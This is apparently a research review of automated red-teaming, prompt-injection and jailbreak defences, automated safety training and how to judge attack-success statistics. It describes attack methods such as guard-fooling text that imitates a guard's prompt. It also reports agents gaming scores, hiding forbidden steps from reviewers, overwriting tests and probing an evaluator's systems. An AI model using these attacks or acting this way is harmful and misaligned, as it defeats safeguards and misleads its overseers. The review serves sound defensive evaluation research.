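OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post about the same system, reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model itself. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 had become safer just by refusing more or doing less, and found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

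GPT-5.6 had more room for improvement on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also kept whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. Across these tests, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors made some scores too low.

The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so it was never trained against the finished model. It could still query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and in one such exercise its success rate stayed below 4%. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a stronger test.

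### Do both sides gain equally?

The same search can improve defences as well as attacks, but the side that adapts last has a large advantage. CoDeL's attacker more than doubled its success rate against a defender that had stopped learning, while its defender learned to stop nearly every attack in a fixed set. DACE's attacker succeeded only 5% of the time against the defender it had trained with, compared with 68% against unfamiliar models.

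After a model is released, the attacker usually moves last, because the model stays the same until its next update and attackers can study it. They also need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of working, the rate OpenAI reports for direct injections, 1,000 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Zhang and colleagues tested this situation by freezing their finished defender and continuing to train the attacker. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.6%, which is encouraging, but the 14% attack success rate against GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB suggests that a different kind of attacker could do better.

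The defender also has advantages, especially in access. OpenAI's attacker can read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and the company keeps GPT-Red for internal use. OpenAI can also copy attacks it observes in the wild, train against them and update the model.

A defender can also change the system around the model, which an outside attacker can't do. OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, so its browser agent asks for confirmation before actions such as purchases. The company also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Even an effective injection can't make an agent send money from a bank account it can't access.

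## Can the same search improve safety training?

AI agents that optimise for several safety benchmarks at once can find training methods that make a model safer, even on tests the agents never saw. Agents that optimise for only one benchmark improve the model's score on it, but often not its scores on other tests of the same failure. Even the successful methods probably make models somewhat worse at following instructions.

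Most of the evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The search is a form of autoresearch, like the searches for attack algorithms, but the agents write programs that train a model instead of attacking one. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that automates safety training against failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

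### How the search works

The study covers ten kinds of failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel, starting from other agents' survey of published methods.

In each round, an agent reads the earlier results, describes a new training method and writes a program to carry it out. The program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and posts the score where all five agents can see it. The search ends after 48 hours or when the scores stop improving. Most searches tried between 150 and 220 methods.

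The agents may not train the target on their own answers or those of any stronger model, so the target can't improve just by copying Claude. Most methods use the target's own answers instead. The best method for deception first records the target's answers to neutrally worded factual questions. It then adds pressure to each question, such as the offer of a tip for a particular answer, and trains the target to give its original answer anyway.

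That alone could teach the model to ignore anything added to a question, including legitimate instructions. The program therefore includes pairs of passages that differ only in one statement, which is true in one passage and false in the other. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Other examples reward it for following harmless formatting instructions.

### A score that requires every benchmark to improve

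The agents see a score based on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For a benchmark $b$, the share of the gap that a method closes is

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}}$$

Here $s_b^{0}$ is the untrained model's score, $s_b$ is the trained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over the $n$ benchmarks:

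$$S=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its arithmetic mean is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0. A method that closes a third of the gap on all three scores 0.33 on both means. Under the geometric mean, an agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing better on the others. A method that makes any benchmark worse also scores zero.

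A poor result on one benchmark can keep the overall score low. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%. This implies it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

The table shows the best score for each failure, along with the hidden benchmark that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden benchmark |
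|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New situations with an incentive to deceive |
| Following prompt injections | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people in various occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of a benchmark used in the search |
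| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark used in the search |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who rely on a false assumption and push back |

### Tests outside the search

The method that scored highest in the search did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. These tests weren't equally demanding. The privacy and power-seeking tests came from benchmarks the agents had already optimised for, while the prompt injection test moved from text tasks to an agent with tools.

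The researchers then took the leading methods from each search and, for each failure, picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because the hidden benchmark had influenced this choice, they used a different final test, an open-source auditing tool called Petri. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario designed to provoke the failure and talks to the target for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

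The improvement in open conversation didn't always match the improvement on the benchmarks. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. That closed 86% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, similar to the 79% closed on the benchmarks. For deception, the score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which closed only 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A developer who reported only the benchmark figure for deception would have greatly overstated the improvement in open conversation.

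Some of the benchmark gains may not have made the model safer. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did as well in the audit as the winner. One near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but left the model worse than no training did, at 8.1 in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell at what point higher benchmark scores stop making the model safer.

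The chosen training programs also improved results on the hidden benchmarks when used on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In the audits, the trained versions were at least as safe as the originals. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

None of these tests searches for an attack against the trained model. Some jailbreak benchmarks use stored prompts from earlier runs of PAIR and GCG, and the jailbreak audit sends one newly invented request. The jailbreak and prompt injection tests are therefore closer to static tests than to the adaptive attacks that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues retested.

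### Why a single benchmark isn't enough

To check whether the gains depended on using several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran a search for prompt injection defences that scored methods on only one, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks from the normal search, it closed 2% of the gap on one and −12% on the other, where the model had become worse. The geometric mean over all three would have been zero.

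The researchers conclude that the method's gains were specific to one benchmark, but in their chart it also closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark with the tool-using agent. A single hidden benchmark can therefore also miss a failure, because a developer who optimised for Open Prompt Injection and then checked the result only on InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised.

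A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on the other two benchmarks and on the share of harmless requests the model answered, none of which the team had optimised for. On average these three scores barely changed, but two of the three fell for every team, including at least one of the jailbreak benchmarks.

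Optimising for one benchmark also rewarded methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that did this too often, but on HarmBench the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Developers are in the same position as these teams when they use one benchmark to choose or tune a model's safety training and then report a better score on it. The score can be accurate but a poor guide to results on other tests of the same failure. The score is stronger evidence if the developer didn't use that benchmark during development, or if the model also improved on several benchmarks from different sources. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would produce gains that carry over, so they recommend optimising for as many as possible.

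### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On deception, they closed 82%, compared with 68%.

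Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, shows a much larger difference on deception, 85% against 20%. But those figures compare the average of the agents' best results over several runs with the average human idea.

Even the comparison between the best ideas favors the agents, because they saw a score after every attempt and could fix whatever was lowering it, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. This mattered a lot under a geometric mean, where an idea that improves every benchmark but one scores zero. For two of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero, and some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

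At their core, the best human and agent methods against deception both trained the model to stand by its honest answers under pressure. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated testing rather than better initial ideas.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Suppose 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score would then be about eight points too high on average. That error would be trivial on jailbreaks but would account for more than half of the difference on deception. A fairer comparison would give researchers the same number of attempts and score both sides' final choices again on new data.

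In a separate experiment, 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This comparison is fairer because agents in both groups could revise their methods. However, both groups had also read the same survey of human research.

### Cheating and the safeguards against it

Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat, so the study has several safeguards. Agents submit a trained model, and a separate user account keeps them from seeing the test questions. Before training, each agent must write a description of its method that it can't change once the results are in. One monitoring model checks the code for benchmark data and for answers copied from stronger models, and another checks that the code matches the description. An agent that edits its code needs new approval.

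After each search, another monitor read the record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. A few cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three in its search, and none became a reported result.

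The true number could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but future models might not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also reports that current research agents are not good enough at finding hacks, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to monitor another.

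The rate also depends heavily on the task. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which Claude agents had to improve a blog post that judge models scored. The agents noticed that identical posts got different scores, and all of them ended up resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked them to try something new, but they soon went back to resubmitting. In another run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone smoothly, having missed an agent that submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row.

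### What the safety gains cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They measured these with 300 knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as formatting rules. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for one of its scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 prompts, a score of 70% has an interval of about six points on either side, so two scores must differ by about 12 points before their intervals separate.

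All ten winning methods passed the capability check, but all ten also lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking, which had the highest safety score, also lowered the maths score by 10 points. The researchers acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but can't show that they are unchanged. A revised version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

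Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. If training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall about one time in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, because the ten searches used only five models and one set of prompts, but a real loss is still the likelier explanation. A search will also tend to lower instruction-following as far as the check permits, because a method that gives up some of it for a higher safety score ranks higher. Using more prompts, or comparing the two models' results on each prompt, would reveal smaller losses.

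Checks on refusals made a large difference in two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure together, using Petri audits and a modified geometric mean. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 22%. Another scored 48%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Without that check, the reported improvement would have been more than twice as large.

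### A trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial safety-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

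The main study used Petri as the final test, but here the agent optimised for it directly. The 65% is therefore the best result from many attempts on the same kind of audit, with no separate test to confirm it, and could overstate how safe the model would be elsewhere. The methods had to pass checks on refusals and on whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which rules out two easy ways of raising the score.

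Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the trial measured only ten failures and left out others that matter in a released product, such as political bias. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Gains on small models may not carry over to production, as an earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents had found ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's supervision. On a small model, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct labels, compared with 23% for methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet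 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

These searches also work only on failures that somebody already knows how to measure. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark score for the agents to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in research that is hard to check, optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

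## How much searching is enough?

No number of failed attacks proves that a system is safe. A failed search is better evidence of safety if the search could adapt to earlier failures and if it breaks comparable systems on the same budget. The number of attempts also matters, but it is easy to misinterpret.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

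$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A low success rate on a single attempt therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

The formula can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average. In the adaptive test of EvoSafeHarness, the attack success rate started at 10.7%. The formula predicts a rate of about 84% after sixteen attempts to revise each injection, but Li and colleagues measured 17.9%.

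Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a gap this large. If attempts on task $i$ succeed with probability $p_i$, the ASR after $k$ attempts on each of $n$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose that out of 100 tasks, an attack always succeeds on 10, succeeds one time in ten on another 10, and never succeeds on the other 80. The average ASR on one attempt is 11%. After sixteen attempts per task, the attacker has broken the 10 easy tasks and about 8 of the next 10, for an ASR of 18%. More attempts would add little, because almost all the remaining tasks can't be broken. The simple formula, which assumes that every task is equally easy to break, gives about 85% for the same 11% average and sixteen attempts.

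EvoSafeHarness's test was also small. The ASR was still 10.7% after two attempts, then rose to 14.3% by the fourth and 17.9% by the eighth. These percentages match 3, 4 and 5 successes in 28 tasks, so the whole rise may come from two tasks. A test that stopped after two attempts would have shown no gain from revising the injections.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much requests vary in difficulty. They attacked Vicuna-7B with 100 harmful requests, first with no safeguard and then with each of seven, and repeated every search three times. In their statistical model, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in success on Vicuna-7B and 50% on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. More attempts on the same requests therefore reveal little about requests outside the set.

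The formula can also predict too few successes. In Jain and colleagues' contests, no attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on the first attempt, so the formula predicts that none ever would. But some succeeded later by learning from the model's replies.

Repeated attempts also have to differ. If the attacker sends the same prompt each time and the model always answers it the same way, 100 attempts are no more informative than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio in its main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00, so for a typical request, nearly every attempt produced a new response.

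### What zero successes show

Suppose $n$ random trials all fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which a run of $n$ failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a success.

The bound assumes independent trials. When Alotaibi and Ahmed put all seven safeguards around Llama 2, none of 300 attacks succeeded, which would give an upper bound of 1%. But the 300 attacks were three runs on each of 100 requests. If runs on the same request always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent trials and the bound would be 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the result as no successful attack found within the search budget, not as a measured rate of zero. With these safeguards, the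 system also refused all 500 harmless requests in the tests.

The bound also covers only attacks from the same pool as the trials, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who optimises. Shilov and colleagues ran the stock attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, with no added defence. The attacks failed in all 100 cases, which put the upper bound on their success rate at 3%. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning then succeeded on 97% of the same cases.

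A low attack success rate under one optimising search doesn't guarantee a low rate under another either. One of the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a guard model, which decides whether a request or answer is harmful. An evolutionary search that recombined 30 stock sentences got past it 3% of the time, after testing a median of 720 candidates per request. An attacker model that reworded the request got past it 19% of the time with only 24 candidates. Against the other six safeguards, the attacker model did much worse than the evolutionary search, as its smaller budget would suggest. The number of candidates therefore didn't reliably predict which search would get past the guard model more often.

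### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Smaller budgets are easy to work out. If $s$ of $M$ stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes a success is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

If 2 of 100 attempts succeeded, a search limited to 10 attempts would have found at least one success 19% of the time. Predicting the success rate for a budget larger than $M$, the number of attempts actually made, requires an assumption about how the curve continues.

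*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that repeatedly makes small random changes to a request. It found that the negative log of the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts $N$, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx aN^{-b}$, and used this pattern to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. It fitted $a$ and $b$ to each curve but did not explain why the curves had that shape.

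The explanation in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, is that requests differ in difficulty. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have almost no chance of success. A measurement at $n$ attempts gives a forecast for $N$:

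$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast ASR at 1,000 attempts is 84%. If many requests are very hard, so that $\alpha$ is 0.1, the forecast is 68%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

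They also found that the attack that does better on the first attempt may not stay ahead. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack using random changes started behind another attack but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. Someone comparing the two on a single attempt would have picked the one that is weaker when an attacker makes 15 attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* disputes the fixed exponent. In its statistical model, very hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the exponent grows with $N$. A forecast that keeps the exponent fixed would underestimate the attack's success at large $N$. When fitted to results from up to 100 attempts, the five-parameter model predicted results at 10,000. But the tests covered only open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside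 attacker can't do.

Developers face a related problem when they release a model, because users will send it far more queries than any test does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and the paper uses this pattern to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

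All these forecasts depend on later attempts or queries resembling the earlier ones. *Escaping Alignment* explicitly excludes searches such as GCG and PAIR, which use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next. The judge's false positives also carry over into the forecasts for repeated sampling, and they accumulate with the number of attempts. All these forecasts are useful for estimating what more attempts with a known attack would achieve, but they don't account for a better attack.

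### Letting an agent attack its developers' own defence

Two stress tests from October 2026 did more than count attempts. Shilov and colleagues tested Heads of Security, their own defence against prompt injection. Language models contain many attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The defence learns how strongly each head should attend to untrusted text, so that the model can use the text without obeying instructions in it.

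The researchers had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol improve a white-box attack from *Claudini* over 50 versions. The agent could read the model's weights, the defence's settings and the results of every earlier attempt, but it could change only the attack. They fixed the six development cases, the suffix length, the computing budget and the test for success. These rules prevented the tricks that agents had used in *Claudini*.

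An attack counted as successful only if its suffix still worked after conversion to ordinary text and the agent under attack then carried out the attacker's tool call. The version with the lowest loss failed on all six development cases. The researchers chose a version that succeeded on three of them, then tested it on 100 AgentDojo cases that the attacking agent had never seen and on 100 held-out InjecAgent cases. The table compares three attacks on InjecAgent, with SecAlign++ as the rival defence.

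| Attack on GPT-OSS-20B | No defence | SecAlign++ | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strongest trained attacker model | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| White-box attack, full budget | 95% | 100% | 90% |

The three systems performed similarly under the stock attack. Heads of Security helped a lot against the trained attacker, which needed only black-box access. Against an attacker with the weights, it mainly increased the computation needed. Reaching a 50% attack success rate took about 2.6 times as much computation as for the other two systems on AgentDojo, and more than three times as much on InjecAgent. The agent had tuned the attack only against Heads of Security, so an attack tuned against the other systems might break them with even less computation.

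A less thorough test could have missed how much the 10% figure depends on the target model's reasoning effort and the attacker's training. The figure is for medium reasoning effort; at low effort, the strongest attacker reached 36%. The 10% also came from an attacker trained against SecAlign++. The attacker trained directly against Heads of Security reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded so rarely in training that it had little to learn from. If the researchers had trained an attacker only against their own defence, the weaker search would have made the defence look more secure.

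Alotaibi and Ahmed saw a similar effect on Llama 2. Their evolutionary search first succeeded on 15% of requests against the undefended model. They then used the prompts it found to start a second search, this time against a safeguard that answers several scrambled copies of each prompt. The improved prompts broke the undefended model on 42% of requests, so the first search had stopped too early.

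### Checking that the search works

The second stress test, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), attacked small guard models. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a harmless passage and text that imitates the guard's own prompt. The guard then tends to assess the harmless passage and lets everything through. Kanwat trained one guard, Shieldstral, to rate the whole text at least as harmful as its most harmful part. The success rate fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on kinds of attack left out of training.

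Kanwat then ran a search with access to the guard's score. It was allowed 300 calls to the guard for each of 50 harmful requests, and it repeatedly modified the best attempt so far. Kanwat also ran two comparisons, the first on the original guard to check that the search worked at all. The second gave the search the same budget but let it add only harmless text that didn't imitate the guard's prompt.

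| Search | Original guard | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Harmless text only | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Training the guard stopped about 99% of the held-out attacks but barely slowed the search. If the search had failed against the trained guard, a broken attack program could not have been the reason, because the search had succeeded every time against the original guard.

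The harmless-text control showed that on 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed without imitating the guard's prompt. More training against imitation would therefore leave much of the weakness in place. Without the control, Kanwat could easily have attributed all 47 successes to imitation.

The control's first attempt, made before it saw any score, got past the trained guard on 6% of requests. With all 300 calls, it got past the guard on 52%. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance, at least one of 300 would almost certainly succeed, so differences in difficulty between requests probably matter here too.

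The earlier test missed the weakness because all its attacks put the added text after the request. In 34 of its 47 wins, the score-guided search put the text before the request, a position that was rare in training. Trying all 654 combinations in Kanwat's list of attack forms, including different positions, still got past the trained guard on only 4 of 50 requests. But this comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback, because the score-guided search also had 500 extra harmless prompts, and every winning attempt used one.

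The test was small and used one training run. It also measured only whether the guard let a request through, not whether another model would have answered it.

### Is searching over text still too weak?

If automated search is bad at finding attacks on language models, its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case that it is bad at this. Programs that attacked image classifiers found worse cases than people did, but text is harder to search, and nobody can write harmfulness as an exact formula. Many of the best attacks on language models used invented personas, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to optimise, while optimisers mostly produced gibberish.

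More computation answers part of the objection. On InjecAgent, Shilov and colleagues' white-box attack broke half the cases defended by Heads of Security with the first 30% of its budget, and 90% with all of it. Stopping early would have made the defence look much stronger. But the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers raised the budget for each case fifty-fold and could test only 20 cases. The attack broke 12 with no defence, 6 with Meta SecAlign and 7 with Heads of Security, but 20 cases are too few to tell which defence is better.

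Language models and agents have weakened the objection more. Attacker models now write readable text and use false authority, disguised requests and several rounds of conversation, the kinds of tactics that Rando and colleagues considered hard to optimise. The attacker model that got past Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard worked this way. Agents can also improve the optimisers, as they did in *Claudini*.

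The same trained attackers reached 97% on an undefended model and only 10% behind Heads of Security. A general weakness of text search can't explain this difference, because it should make the search fail against comparable systems too. The difference is good evidence that the defence makes this kind of attack harder. Rando and colleagues are still right that a failed search can't establish security, and Shilov and colleagues say the same about their own defence, which a different attack with access to the weights did defeat.

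A system that survives a strong automated search is a good candidate for human testing. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively broke every scenario that the automated search missed.

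## When does a benchmark result deserve belief?

A low attack success rate (ASR) deserves belief when the attack had a real chance of succeeding and the scorer would have detected a success. Readers can usually judge both from the published account alone. They can catch most of the failures that researchers have exposed through adversarial search by asking nine questions.

### Nine questions to ask

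1. Who is the attacker? The account should state what the attacker can read, change and spend. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside the rules, and readers can't tell which attackers the result covers. Shilov and colleagues' defence, for example, held up well against an attacker without the model's weights but not against one that had them.

2. Did somebody design the attack for this defence? A defence can learn to resist the test instead of the threat. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained against the gradient search GCG. It also resisted other attacks that try to force the same opening words, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on them.

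3. Does the same attack work without the defence? If it doesn't, its failure is no evidence for the defence, because the model may have resisted by itself or the attack program may have a bug. Such bugs are hard to spot. In one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, mishandling an invisible token that stands for a space cut GCG's success rate by 28% without any obvious error.

4. Have people checked the scorer on outputs from this attack? A judge model that does well on ordinary answers can do little better than chance on flagged attack outputs. Judges also make simple mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post, describes a web-browsing test that accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a 63-minute route. When code does the scoring, people should still read some of the cases it passed and failed.

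5. Can the agent reach the scoring code? SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent could overwrite the tests without the password and score 100%. Current models try such things unprompted. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When a faulty setup made one test impossible, AISI reports, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

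6. How useful is the defended system? An agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%. It can even pass capability tests. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38%, compared with 35% for an agent running GPT-4o. Some of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts them as passed if nothing changes. A safety result should therefore include utility with and without attacks. For a chatbot, it should also include the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

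7. Did the final test use data that the search never saw? This applies to searches for defences as well as attacks, since either can fit the peculiarities of its development tasks. A different kind of task is a stronger check than more tasks of the same kind, which failed to expose a GPT-5.5 agent's shortcut in *Claudini*.

8. How many attempts, cases and runs lie behind the figure? If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40 prompts, and many papers don't explain how they picked theirs. The account should also state how many versions the researchers tried, because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. The way the model picks its words matters too. Most jailbreak tests always take the most probable next token, but deployed chatbots pick partly at random, so a model that refuses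 in the test may sometimes comply in use.

9. Can outsiders attack the system? Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, then release the code with an easy way for other people to query it. Outsiders may try attacks that the developers never considered.

Some of these checks matter more than others. A missing confidence interval makes a result less precise, but without an adaptive attack, even an ASR of zero is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. Most of the checks also matter more for claims of safety than for claims of weakness. One valid successful attack refutes the claim that a defence always works, even if it comes from a small study with no held-out data.

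### What the published guidelines cover

Three sets of guidelines cover parts of this list. Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions, mostly about how a benchmark runs and scores agents. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items on whether the tasks require the ability being tested, whether the scorer recognises success, and whether the authors report their results properly. Beyer and colleagues make recommendations for jailbreak research.

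| Check | Agent-Eval Checklist | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | No | No | Partly |
| Attack designed for the defence | No | No | No |
| Attack works without the defence | No | No | No |
| People check the judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring code out of reach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utility or refusals reported | No | No | Yes |
| Data the search never saw | No | Partly | Partly |
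| Attempts and uncertainty | No | Partly | Yes |
| Open to outside testers | No | Yes | Partly |

The two agent checklists concentrate on scoring because they were written for capability benchmarks, where the main danger is an agent that earns marks it doesn't deserve. Both require designers to keep answers away from the agent, to stop its text from steering a judge model, and to test the benchmark with an agent that does nothing. The Agent-Eval Checklist gives more practical detail, including instructions to run the scoring outside the agent's container, copy the agent's files out before inspecting them, and count crashed tasks in the denominator. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also requires evidence that the judge agrees with people and a measure of statistical significance.

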